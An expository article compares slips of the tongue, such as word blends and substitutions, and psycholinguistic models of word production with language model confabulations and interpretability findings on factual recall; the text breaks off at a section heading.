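# What Blended Words and Other Speech Errors Reveal about Language Model Confabulations

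## Speech errors, confabulations and the case for comparing them

Speech errors, or slips of the tongue, are unintended departures from what a speaker planned to say. All fluent speakers make them, and some involve whole words. For example, a speaker with both "Papa" and "Dad" in mind may say "Pad" (Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues, 2023, *A New Corpus of Lexical Substitution and Word Blend Errors*). Psycholinguists, who study how the mind handles language, use such errors to work out how people find and pronounce words.

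Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also seem to combine real details into false ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of reference lists in computing education research, found 30 references with fabricated details across 14 papers. One of them gave the title, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) of a real paper, but credited it to prominent researchers in the field who had not written it. Nobody watched a model write that reference, however, so the error may have another source. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which re-checked suspect references in surveys of AI research, points out that people who write references from memory can make similar mistakes, and that reference software can pass on bad data.

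The resemblance between speech errors and confabulations may be only superficial. Speech errors fall into a few kinds, and psycholinguists have theories of word production that explain why those kinds occur. If these theories also explained the false statements of language models, they would help predict which wrong answers to expect and which ones readers will miss. If they don't, the word "blend" refers to two unrelated things.

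### Kinds of slip

A blend joins parts of two identifiable items, called its parents. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, recorded "clarinola", from "clarinet" and "viola". Garrett (1975), in *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, gives "lection", from "lecture" and "lesson", and "upcited", from "excited" and "upset".

In a substitution, one complete existing item takes the place of another, as when someone says "dinner" for "lunch". These are co-hyponyms, members of the same category. In other substitutions, which are form-related, the wrong word sounds or looks like the intended one, as in "oral" for "oil". In an early German case reprinted in *Speech errors*, a speaker says that specimens go in the *Briefkasten* (letter box) instead of the *Brutkasten* (incubator). A mixed error is related to the intended word in both meaning and form, such as "snakes"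 for "snails".

How similar two words must sound for an error to count as form-related is a matter of convention. Alderete and colleagues required two shared sounds in the same order for words of one syllable ("phone" and "friend" pass) and three for longer words. By that measure, about 20% of the 1,094 substitutions they analysed were form-related. Mixed errors made up about 5%, while earlier research had estimated that chance would produce less than 0.5%. Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, also found that wrongly chosen words often resemble the intended word in both meaning and form. Blends are much rarer than substitutions. The database behind the corpus contains roughly 10,000 errors from English conversation, and it yielded 114 blends and 1,847 substitutions before exclusions.

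Some speech errors fit more than one category. Alderete (2025), in *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database*, estimates that about 14% of the errors filed as sound substitutions could instead be word substitutions, because the swapped sound makes a real word. About 6% of the word substitutions could be sound errors. The database records the likelier analysis and notes the alternative.

Classifying model output requires one more category, the invention, which is a false output with no identifiable source. Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, imagines a grocer's chatbot that lists "Upright Harold" among its apples, although the phrase does not occur in its training data. Such a case complicates any comparison with slips, because the chatbot has not confused one apple with another.

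### How slips became evidence

Systematic collection of speech errors began in Vienna with the philologist Rudolf Meringer and the neurologist Carl Mayer, who published *Versprechen und Verlesen* ("Misspeaking and Misreading") in 1895. According to Cutler and Fay's (1978) *Introduction* to a reissue of the book, Meringer wrote down every error he noticed when he could, along with its context and the speaker's own impression of which forms had competed. He started out looking for the causes of sound change in languages, but came to think that slips and certain sound changes had a common cause in the psychology of language, and that slips were worth studying for their own sake: "The cover is lifted from the clockwork". Sigmund Freud used the collection to argue that slips reveal repressed thoughts, offering psychoanalytic readings of eight of its thousands of errors. This use of the collection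 infuriated Meringer.

Fromkin's paper revived the subject. She worked mainly from more than 600 errors that she and her acquaintances had noted. Where possible, particularly with blends, she asked speakers what they had been thinking of saying. One of her examples shows how an error can reveal the order of steps in producing speech. A speaker who intended "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument". The article changed to suit the misplaced sounds, so the sounds must have moved before the article took its final form. Garrett, working with S. R. Shattuck on some 3,400 errors, extended this reasoning to whole sentences. He found that different kinds of error were subject to different restrictions, and he assigned them to different levels of processing between the message and the movements of the mouth.

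All of this assumes that the processes that produce ordinary speech also produce slips. Cutler and Fay regard this as the great strength of the evidence, because people in casual conversation don't adopt the special strategies they might use for a laboratory task.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a prompt $q$ is therefore a product of single steps:

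$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

There are several ways to pick the next token. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1 (invented numbers, treating each name as one token). Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so it returns "Canberra" every time. Plain sampling draws in proportion to the probabilities and returns "Sydney" about three times in ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At $T = 0.5$, the three names get roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, discards the least likely tokens before drawing. With a threshold of 0.8, it would keep "Canberra" and "Sydney" and drop "Melbourne".

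Each token the model produces becomes part of its input, so early tokens affect later ones. If the model draws "Sydney", the rest of the answer continues a text that already contains "Sydney". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, note that earlier prompts and replies in a conversation also affect later replies. Names and titles usually take several tokens, so an answer could in principle start as one name or title and finish as another.

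The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developers adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, partly on human judgements of its answers. Neither stage adds a separate routine for false answers. Glassner stresses that everything a chatbot produces, true or false, comes from predicting what comes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. A sceptic may see this as a reason to stop looking for different kinds of error.

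 Slips suggest otherwise: they too come out of the machinery that produces correct speech, and they still fall into kinds.

### What researchers mean by "confabulation"

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Writers on AI adopted it because "hallucination" suggests faulty perception, and chatbots don't perceive anything. In its broadest use, it means any false statement that a language model presents as fact. A faculty page at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, *confabulating instead of hallucinating in chatgpt and generative ai errors* (2023), uses the term this way and counts invented references as confabulations. From here on, the term has this broad meaning, except where a study defines it differently.

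A second, narrower use keeps "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example, though it calls the error a hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for a date and told to answer only if the date was known. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month comes first), 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong.

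Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a third. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion", which they found much easier to repair in their tests. If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, they count the error as neither.

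The second and third senses overlap, but each covers errors that the other doesn't. A model that answers "Sydney" to every wording of the Australian question confabulates by Kim and colleagues' test, but its answer isn't arbitrary. If DeepSeek-V3 had given the right date on its fourth attempt, its first three answers would still have been arbitrary, but Kim and colleagues would have called the error a semantic illusion. So a finding about "confabulations" in one study may not apply to another.

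"Hallucination" has no agreed definition either. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

Pantsar and Fabry would drop both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that confabulation has no settled definition even in people, and that if it means only false memories of personal experience, it cannot apply to chatbots, which have no such experiences. This is a fair objection to using the word as an explanation, but a weaker one to using it as a label. Another of their arguments supports comparing chatbot errors with slips of the tongue. They reject "hallucination" partly because it is a term for perception, whereas chatbot text comes from language production. Slips of the tongue are also errors of language production, so they at least come from the right domain.

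### The objection from intention

A slip is an error relative to what the speaker meant to say. Alderete defines one as "an unintended, nonhabitual deviation from a speech plan", and Garrett's account of speaking starts from a "communicative intention". A language model may have neither a speech plan nor a communicative intention.

Researchers need to know what a speaker intended for two reasons. The first is to distinguish slips from ignorance. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so has made a mistake, but not a slip. The second is to identify the words that were combined in a blend. "Pad" is an ordinary English word, and we can recognize it as a blend only if we know that the speaker had "Papa" and "Dad" in mind.

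Researchers can compare a model's output with the true answer instead of with an intention. This standard is easy to apply, and most tests of models use it, but it can't distinguish a slip from ignorance. A model that never learned a fact and a model that learned it but produced something else both score as wrong. The true answer also doesn't identify the second of the two items combined in a blend.

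The model's answers to reworded questions are a better stand-in, and Kim and colleagues' test in effect uses them. A correct answer to a reworded question suggests that the model had the information all along. But the result depends on which rewordings are tried. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, adding more can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. A model guessing between two options will also soon be right by chance. Even a correct answer that isn't a guess shows only what the model can produce under another prompt, not what it was about to produce under the first.

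For blends, the most useful substitute may be a record of what the model read. *Phantom Merge* (2026) studies agents, which are models that search and use tools before they answer. Such an agent chooses one item, such as a product, and then describes it. If a claim has no support in what the agent read about that item but matches another item it read about, the second item is an identifiable source. If the claim has no source at all and contradicts nothing the agent read, the paper calls it a pure hallucination, which is close to an invention. This method doesn't require a view about intentions, but it works only if the sources are in the record, and they usually aren't when a model answers from training alone.

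Sometimes an error can be judged against the rest of the answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reply about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, that began with "Adam Silver" and then switched to "Stern". The taxonomy classifies this as a nonsensical response, but David Stern was Silver's predecessor, so a psycholinguist would immediately suspect a substitution.

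Human intentions cannot be observed directly either. A substitution leaves no trace of the intended word, so collectors rely heavily on speakers correcting themselves, which they did in about 80% of the substitutions that Alderete and colleagues analysed. Even a correction is imperfect evidence, and *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how word predictability affects speech, treats the corrected word as a noisy guide to the intended one. But a speaker can usually be asked what they meant to say, and there is good reason to think they had a plan. Whether anything inside a model plays the role of that plan is an empirical question, which the generation loop alone does not settle. Until someone answers it, the objection is a strong reason not to call a model's error a slip, but a much weaker reason not to ask whether model and human errors follow the same patterns.

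### Fusions that are not errors

People also blend words on purpose, as Lewis Carroll did when he made "frumious" out of "fuming" and "furious". Fromkin set such coinages aside, although she thought they usually followed the same rules as real slips. She found "frumious" slightly off because the first syllables of the two words begin alike, so a speaker who blended them by accident would more likely say something like "fumious".

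Conceptual blending is a separate idea, a theory of thought in which people combine features of different concepts into a new meaning that suits the situation. *Conceptual Blending in Humans and Language Models* (Lynn, 2026) argues that human blends serve a person's goals, while those of language models arise from next-token prediction, influenced by training and the prompt. A model that invents an instrument, half clarinet and half viola, for a children's story has done what the user wanted, but it would be confabulating if it included the same instrument in an answer about the make-up of Mozart's orchestra.

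## How speakers come to blend or swap words

Accidental blends and substitutions are rare. Levelt (1993) cites a count by Garnham and colleagues, who found 86 wrongly selected words and 105 other slips in a corpus of 200,000 spoken words, or about one slip per thousand words. Levelt puts the speaking vocabulary of an educated adult at about 30,000 words, give or take a factor of two. In fluent conversation, people produce two or three words a second, according to *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999). A theory of word production has to explain why the right word nearly always comes out, and why a wrong word is so often related to the right one.

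### From concept to sounds

Suppose a speaker names a picture of a cat. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, in *Word Production*, describe two steps that most researchers accept. The speaker first uses the concept of the animal to find a lemma, which is a word's entry in the mental lexicon, with its meaning and grammar but not its sounds. The speaker then uses the lemma to retrieve the sounds of "cat". Choosing the wrong lemma gives an error like "dog", while retrieving the wrong sounds gives one like "cap".

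Part of the evidence for this division comes from words on the tip of the tongue. Speakers of languages with grammatical gender can sometimes give the gender of a noun whose sounds they can't recall, which suggests that they have already found the lemma. Results from picture-word interference experiments are also consistent with the division. In these experiments, people name a picture while trying to ignore a distractor word that they see or hear at about the same time. Naming times change when the distractor is related to the picture's name in meaning or in sound, but distractors related in meaning have their strongest effect earlier than those related in sound.

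The concept of a cat also partly activates the lemmas for "dog" and "rat", because their meanings overlap with that of "cat". Activation is a number representing how ready an item is for use. A competitor is any item other than the right one that is active when the speaker chooses. Theories of word production disagree about how competitors affect the choice and whether the sounds of words can influence it.

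### Dell's interactive model

Gary Dell's model is a network of nodes in three layers: features of meaning, words, and sounds. *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production* (Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues, 2003) describes the version that Dell and others published in 1997. Each word connects to its sounds and to ten features, and words with related meanings share three features. All connections run both ways, so an active sound raises the activation of every word that contains it.

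A run begins with a burst of activation to the features of the intended word. On each time step, every node loses part of its activation, receives some from its neighbours and picks up a little random noise:

$$A_j(t) = (1-q)\,A_j(t-1) + \sum_i w_{ij}\,A_i(t-1) + \varepsilon_j(t)$$

Here $A_j(t)$ is the activation of node $j$ at step $t$, $q$ is the share of activation that decays at each step, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from node $i$ to node $j$, and $\varepsilon_j(t)$ is the noise. After eight steps, the model selects the most active word and gives it a new burst of activation. After eight more steps, it selects the most active sounds for the beginning, middle and end of the syllable.

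The noise makes errors possible. This example uses invented activations for the last step before the model selects a word. Half of each node's activation decays ($q = 0.5$), and every connection has a strength of 0.1. On the previous step, "cat" had an activation of 0.40, and "rat" and "dog" had 0.30 each. The ten features of "cat" are at 0.10 each, and "rat" and "dog" each share three of them (their other features are inactive). Among the sounds, the vowel and final consonant that "cat" and "rat" share are at 0.3, the first consonant of "cat" is at 0.2, and all the others are at 0.1.

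| Word | Left after decay | From features | From sounds | Total before noise | Noise | Final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| rat | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.25 | +0.08 | 0.33 |
| dog | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | +0.08 | 0.29 |

"Rat" overtakes "cat" by 0.01, so the model produces "rat". "Dog" got the same boost from noise but falls short because it shares no sounds with "cat". Feedback from sounds raised "cat" even more than "rat", so it helped "rat" only against "dog". Without that feedback, "rat" and "dog" would have tied. In this example, then, feedback has more effect on which wrong word the model produces than on whether it produces a wrong word at all.

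Dell's team used two versions of a six-word network. Only one version contained a word like "rat" that could produce a mixed error, and they ran it 10% of the time. They chose this setup so that random output from the network would contain roughly the same mix of error types as random output in English. With these settings, the model produced a mix of errors similar to that of healthy speakers naming pictures. The match would be more impressive if nobody had tuned the network, but it does show that noise in an otherwise accurate system can produce the familiar kinds of slip.

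### WEAVER++ and the selection ratio

WEAVER++, the model that Levelt and colleagues favour, also goes from concept to lemma to sounds, but activation flows only forwards. Sounds cannot affect the choice of lemma. The model's main purpose is to explain how long people take to find the right word, and its selection rule reflects this. If the model has not yet selected a lemma, the chance that it selects the target lemma $m$ on the current step is the target's share of all lemma activation:

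$$P(\text{select } m \text{ at step } t \mid \text{nothing selected yet}) = \frac{A_m(t)}{\sum_i A_i(t)}$$

Without the contribution from sounds or the noise, "cat" in the same three-word example has an activation of 0.30 and the other two words have 0.18 each. The ratio for "cat" is 0.30/0.66, or about 0.45. If the activations stayed the same, the model would need 2.2 steps on average to select "cat". If the word "dog" is then printed across the picture, raising the activation of "dog" to 0.48, the ratio falls to 0.30/0.96, or about 0.31, and the average wait rises to 3.2 steps. This is how WEAVER++ explains why a distractor with a related meaning slows people down.

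In Dell's model, the same boost would make the speaker say "dog", since "dog" would be the most active word. WEAVER++ avoids this by checking that the lemma belongs to the intended concept (the "VER" in its name stands for verification). The speaker says a wrong word only if the check fails or they started from the wrong concept. Competing words, which cause errors in Dell's model, therefore mostly cause delay in WEAVER++.

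### Do sounds influence the choice of word?

An experiment by Peterson and Savoy, which Dell and colleagues describe, gives evidence that the steps are not strictly separate. Participants named pictures, but on some trials a printed word appeared and they had to read it aloud instead. They nearly always called one of the pictures a "couch" and rarely a "sofa". When the printed word appeared 150 milliseconds after this picture, they read "count" faster than usual, presumably because the sounds of "couch" were active. They also read "soda" faster, which suggests that the sounds of "sofa" were active too. Neither effect appeared at 50 milliseconds.

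So the sounds of a competing word can become active before the speaker has settled on which word to say. Most researchers now accept that this happens to some degree. Defenders of strict stages can reply that "couch" and "sofa" are a special case, because the speaker might briefly select both lemmas. On either account, speakers in the experiment had the sounds of two near-synonyms active at once, which blending them would require.

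Feedback from sounds to words is a stronger claim, and two patterns in speech errors support it. One is that mixed errors occur more often than chance would predict, which is called the mixed-error effect. Dell and colleagues give the example of Joe Biden, who called the pope the "president" when he was US vice president. The two words both name powerful offices and start with "p". In Dell's model, the "p" of "pope" would feed activation back to "president", much as the shared sounds helped "rat" in the worked example.

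The other pattern is the lexical bias effect, in which slips of individual sounds form real words more often than chance would predict. Baars, Motley and MacKay (1975) found a way to provoke such slips. Their participants silently read a series of word pairs such as "dog bone" and "dust ball", all beginning with "d" and "b", and then had to say a pair such as "barn door" aloud. Some said "darn bore". These slips were more likely when the result was a pair of real words. Dell's team estimated that replacing the first sound of an English word at random gives a nonword about 80% of the time, so without any bias most slips of this kind would be nonsense. Feedback would explain the bias, because only sounds that make up a word get support from a word's node.

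Another possible explanation for both effects is that speakers check their words before saying them and miss some errors more often than others. Such a check would stop many nonwords. It would also stop "dog" for "cat" more often than "rat" for "cat", because "rat" is harder to tell from the intended word. Dell and colleagues accept that checking produces at least part of the lexical bias. Naming errors in aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, have not settled the question either. Ruml and colleagues found that a version of the model without feedback fitted the errors of 50 Italian patients as well as the version with it.

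According to the feedback explanation, similar sounds make a wrong word more likely to be selected, while according to the editing explanation, they make the error harder to catch afterwards. On either explanation, we should expect the errors people say aloud to resemble the intended word, and this is the part of the theory we can use in a comparison with language models.

### Where blends come from

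Levelt proposed in 1989 that blends and substitutions begin at different points. As Alderete and colleagues summarize the proposal, a blend begins when a speaker confuses two very similar concepts. Someone describing a bad film might have both "horrible" and "terrible" in mind. Each concept activates its own lemma, the sounds of both words end up in the same place in the sentence, and the speaker says "herrible". A substitution begins later, with a single concept. A speaker who has only lunch in mind activates the lemma for "lunch", but the lemma for "dinner" competes with it and is selected instead.

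If Levelt is right, the words that combine in a blend should mostly be synonyms, while substitutions should mostly involve more loosely related words, such as antonyms and co-hyponyms. Levelt had little evidence of synonym substitutions, but recognized that they might go unnoticed. Saying "sofa" for "couch", for example, hardly changes the meaning.

However, blends can also combine words that aren't exact synonyms. Malmström and Paradis (2003), in *Modelling speech production*, describe the words that blend as "functional synonyms", meaning words that could serve the same purpose in the sentence. Their Swedish collection includes blends of words that mean nearly the same, such as those for "pants" and "trousers", but also of the words for "novels" and "short stories", and of the names of two handball teams, Drott and Saab. One speaker, warning somebody to be careful with either their hair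 (*håret*) or the candle (*ljuset*), said *huset*, which happens to mean "the house". Their meanings have little in common, but either word would have served as a warning. The collection contains no blends of antonyms.

Malmström and Paradis also consider dividing blends by whether their parents share sounds. Following Laubstein's work on English, they assume that blends whose parents share no sounds, such as "shromkin" from "she" and "Fromkin", form when the speaker is choosing lemmas. Blends whose parents share sounds, such as "herrible", would form later, when the speaker is assembling the sounds. If so, similar sounds could make up for a looser match in meaning, so not every blend would need two nearly identical concepts.

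### What the corpus shows

The best evidence on Levelt's proposal comes from the corpus of Alderete and colleagues. Alderete and 18 trained students collected errors from recordings, mostly podcasts such as *Astronomy Cast*, and could replay any passage, whereas earlier collectors noted down errors as they heard them. A separate analyst then checked each error. Such checks can exclude many submissions. In *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese*, Alderete (2024) reports that analysts in a companion project on Cantonese rejected about a third of the errors that collectors had submitted, for reasons such as false starts and changes of plan.

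Alderete and colleagues excluded substitutions of grammatical words such as "the", and errors in which both words were forms of the same lemma. That left 1,094 substitutions of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 106 blends. Two graduate students read the errors in full context and sorted them by how the two words were related in meaning. They agreed on 68.57% of the errors, or 73.05% counting their second choices. The team called this moderate agreement, and Alderete reviewed all the errors as a third judge to settle the classification.

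| Relation between the two words | Blends (106) | All substitutions (1,094) | Substitutions not drawn from context and not form-related (671) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 35.85% | 7.59% | 9.09% |
| Co-hyponyms | 21.70% | 22.39% | 30.70% |
| Antonyms | 3.77% | 4.20% | 5.37% |
| One more general than the other | 4.72% | 6.49% | 8.49% |
| Linked by theme | 14.15% | 18.74% | 21.46% |
| Unrelated | 19.81% | 40.59% | 24.89% |

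Synonyms are almost five times as common among blends as among substitutions, as Levelt's proposal predicts. The coders disagreed so much that a difference of one or two percentage points means little, but a gap of 28 points is hard to explain by coding alone. Still, 64% of the blends had parents that were not synonyms, and for about a fifth of the blends the coders saw no relation in meaning between the parents. Some of these parents may be functional synonyms, like the hair and the candle.

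The corpus also shows that people do substitute synonyms, which Levelt had left as an open question. One podcast speaker said "dedicated" and then corrected it to "devoted", and another said "home" for "house". Of the 83 synonym errors, 19% were ungrammatical in context and 31% were grammatical but odd. The only fault in the other half was that the speaker had wanted a different word. The team compared the records of nine collectors, none of whom had been told to look for synonym errors. Eight had noted some, and the ninth had recorded only 21 errors of any kind. Earlier collections in English and Mandarin contain similar proportions. Blends and substitutions therefore involve the same kinds of word pair in different proportions, so the difference between Levelt's two origins is one of degree.

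Listeners may still have missed many synonym substitutions. A blend such as "herrible" sounds wrong whatever its two source words mean, but "home" for "house" is easy to overlook. Synonyms would make up the same share of substitutions as of blends only if the recordings contained about 565 synonym substitutions instead of 83. The collectors would then have missed 85% of them while missing none of the other kinds. Alderete and colleagues think their counts are close to the true distribution, partly because speakers corrected synonym substitutions about as often as other substitutions. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a correction also helps a listener notice an error. But the difference they found is large enough that some undercounting probably wouldn't account for it.

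Grammar limits the errors much more tightly than meaning does. In 92.63% of the substitutions, the wrong word belonged to the same word class as the intended one, so nouns replaced nouns and verbs replaced verbs. Coppock (2009), in *Parallel grammatical encoding in sentence production*, proposes an explanation based on blends of whole phrases, such as "cast into question", from "call into question" and "cast into doubt". Coppock suggests that a speaker builds both phrases in the same workspace, where words with the same grammatical role compete for a single slot. For example, one speaker blended "if we were caught" and "if we were found out" into "if we were caught out". "Caught" and "found" competed for the verb slot and "caught" filled it, while "out" stayed because no other word competed with it.

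To test this, Coppock had a computer recombine the words of each pair of phrases in other ways, and compared these artificial blends with the real ones. Two words with the same role were less likely to appear together in real blends than in artificial ones. Because real blends might have stood out only by being more fluent than random mixtures, Coppock also allowed for how common each sequence of words and of word classes was in ordinary conversation, and the effect remained.

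### The argument from opportunity

In 444 of the 1,094 substitutions, or 41%, the two words were unrelated in meaning. This was the largest group, and it seems hard to explain with any theory based on meaning, but some of these errors have other explanations. Speakers sometimes say a word they have just used or are about to use, and 55% of the substitutions drawn from the surrounding talk were unrelated in meaning. Others arise from similar sounds, and 76% of these form-related errors were unrelated in meaning. When Alderete and colleagues set both groups aside, unrelated words fell to 25% of the remaining 671 errors, and co-hyponyms became the largest group.

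That still leaves 167 errors with no obvious cause. Alderete and colleagues suggest that unrelated words turn up because they make up almost the whole vocabulary, even though each one has very little chance of replacing the intended word. Of the 671 errors, 504 involve related words. If a typical word had 30 relatives in a vocabulary of 30,000, each relative would be about 3,000 times as likely to intrude as each unrelated word. With 300 relatives, it would be about 300 times as likely. Meaning therefore strongly affects which words intrude, even though a quarter of these errors show no sign of it.

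Opportunity may also explain why speakers substitute co-hyponyms about three times as often as synonyms, since English may have more co-hyponyms. The difference is otherwise puzzling, because in both Dell's model and WEAVER++, words that overlap more in meaning should activate each other more, and synonyms overlap more than co-hyponyms do. If a count of the vocabulary showed that English doesn't have more co-hyponyms, the models would need a way to make synonym substitutions less likely. Alderete and colleagues suggest that WEAVER++ could do this by weakening certain links between concepts.

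Speakers draw on the same vocabulary for blends and substitutions, yet synonyms outnumber co-hyponyms only in blends. The supply of synonyms therefore cannot explain the difference. This is a good reason to think Levelt was right that blends start from closer concepts than substitutions do, even if the boundary is blurred.

Mixed errors make up 5.21% of the substitutions in the corpus, which is two or three times the share expected by chance. Alderete and colleagues cite a chance rate less than a tenth of that share, but Dell's team estimated that rate for a speaker who produces random sounds, and 80% of this speaker's output would be nonwords. The corpus figure covers only real words, so it should be compared with the random speaker's real words, of which about 2% would be mixed errors.

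A sharper comparison uses only the errors related in meaning to the intended word and measures how many also sound like it. In the corpus, 57 of 650 did, or 9%. The estimates from Dell's team imply that 29% would by chance, which would reverse the mixed-error effect. The two figures are probably not comparable, because Alderete and colleagues adapted the rule for deciding when words sound alike, and the 29% is derived from two very small estimates. The corpus is therefore weak evidence for the effect. The studies of natural slips and picture naming that Dell and colleagues review provide stronger support, because meaning-related errors in those studies resembled the intended words in sound more than chance would predict.

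### Four predictions for language models

If confabulations arise in the way that speech errors do, they should show the following patterns.

1. Errors come from competitors close in meaning, and blends come from the closest. The two words had some relation in meaning in 59% of the substitutions in the corpus and 80% of the blends. When a model gives a wrong answer that names something real, it should usually name a near relative of the right answer. When it fuses two items, they should be closer to each other than the right and wrong answers in a typical substitution. Closeness has to include items that would serve the same purpose in the answer, since the Swedish blends show that dictionary meaning alone is too strict.

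2. The wrong item keeps the category of the right one. A false date should replace a date, and the wrong person should replace a person. This prediction is easy for a model to meet, because the words around a gap usually show what kind of thing belongs there. A fluent system that knew nothing about the answer would still put a year after "born in". Frequent changes of category would count against the comparison with speech errors, but a constant category does little to support it.

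3. The more strongly activated competitor wins. This is true by definition in Dell's model, but nobody can measure the activation of a word in a speaker's mind, so researchers often use word frequency as a stand-in. Malmström and Paradis describe an older theory in which each word has a detector that fires once it has enough evidence, and the detectors for common words need less. Common words should then replace rare ones more often than the reverse.

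The human data support this only weakly. When speakers in the corpus replaced a word with a more general or more specific one, the replacement was more general in 66% of cases, as with "people" for "men". General words are often more common, but speakers may prefer them because they are general. Naming times are evidence against the idea. Miozzo and Caramazza (2003) found that rare distractors slowed picture naming more than common ones, although common words should compete more strongly. They suggested that people have to reject the distractor before naming the picture, and can do this faster with a common word. Oppenheim and Nozari (2024) argue that the effects of related words on naming reflect how active the words are, and do little to narrow down theories of how speakers select words.

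Researchers can read off the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token. But under greedy decoding the model always outputs the most likely token, so finding that an output token was the most likely one adds no information. Researchers can learn more by asking what makes a competing token likely, especially whether wrong answers are more common in the training text, or more closely related to the question, than the right ones.

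4. Errors resemble the target in form more often than chance allows. Wrong names should look or sound like the right ones, beyond what their meaning explains. If the lexical bias also carries over, errors of spelling should tend to produce other real words or names. The chance rate has to come from the same material as the errors. One way to get it is to pair each wrong answer with the right answer to a different question of the same kind, and count how many of these pairs look alike. Otherwise two drug names with the same standard ending could pass for a slip of form, when all they show is that both drugs belong to the same class.

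## How a language model settles among competing answers

Psycholinguists can only infer which words competed in a speaker's mind, mostly from speech errors and how long people take to name things. Researchers who study a language model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, change some of those numbers and run the model again. This lets them look directly for the kind of competition that theories of speech errors assume.

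### From the question to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

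$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution from the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can do the same with the vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest at that point. This technique is called the logit lens (a logit is one of these scores). A review of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), illustrates it with a model in which "cat" emerges before the final layer.

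In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, finish sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). They blocked attention between chosen positions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Their results suggest three steps. First, the early layers build up a representation of the subject at the last token of its name. When the team read off the 50 highest-scoring tokens there, up to about half were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Second, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final position, where the answer will appear. Blocking this transfer cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Third, some layers later, the model uses the relation to extract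 the matching attribute from the subject's representation. Blocking attention to the subject at this stage cut the probability by up to 60%. Attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, do most of the extraction. The team observed extraction in about 70% of predictions. They examined only correct answers, so these steps describe successful recall.

The relation and the subject in a prompt can affect a model's answer at different layers. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, ran four small models on prompts such as "The capital of France is". At a single layer, Agarwal replaced the vector at the final position with the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan. When the swap was in a late layer, the models tended to answer "Japanese", the other prompt's answer. When it was in a middle layer, they tended to answer "French", which combines the new relation,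 language, with the original subject, France. Across the four models, the relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did.

The answer "French" combines half of one question with half of another. This shows that the parts of a question reach the answer separately, which means they could get mixed up. Agarwal forced this mixture, however, so models may not make such errors on their own.

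The three steps are also a simplification. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to retrieve a fact, such as that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. For most facts, the model needed several layers that were not next to each other, and most facts also had at least one alternative route through other layers. So we shouldn't picture a fact as a single node, like those in Dell's model, whose activation can be compared with its neighbour's.

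Language models also have no obvious counterpart to the lemma. The closest candidate comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026), which searched for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found a neuron for Barack Obama that usually responded to misspellings of his name too. Reversing its effect removed most of the model's recall about Obama but left its recall about Donald Trump almost intact. Of the neurons they found for 200 well-known names, 131 passed this kind of test. They also replaced names with "X" and switched on the matching neuron. A correct answer then appeared among the top five tokens for 63% of the questions that the model could answer with the name present, compared with 2% when they switched on another name's neuron.

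These neurons resemble lemmas because they identify an item independently of its spelling. But they respond to a name in the question, whereas a lemma belongs to the word the speaker is about to say. The evidence was also weaker in the other six models.

### How separate contributions add up

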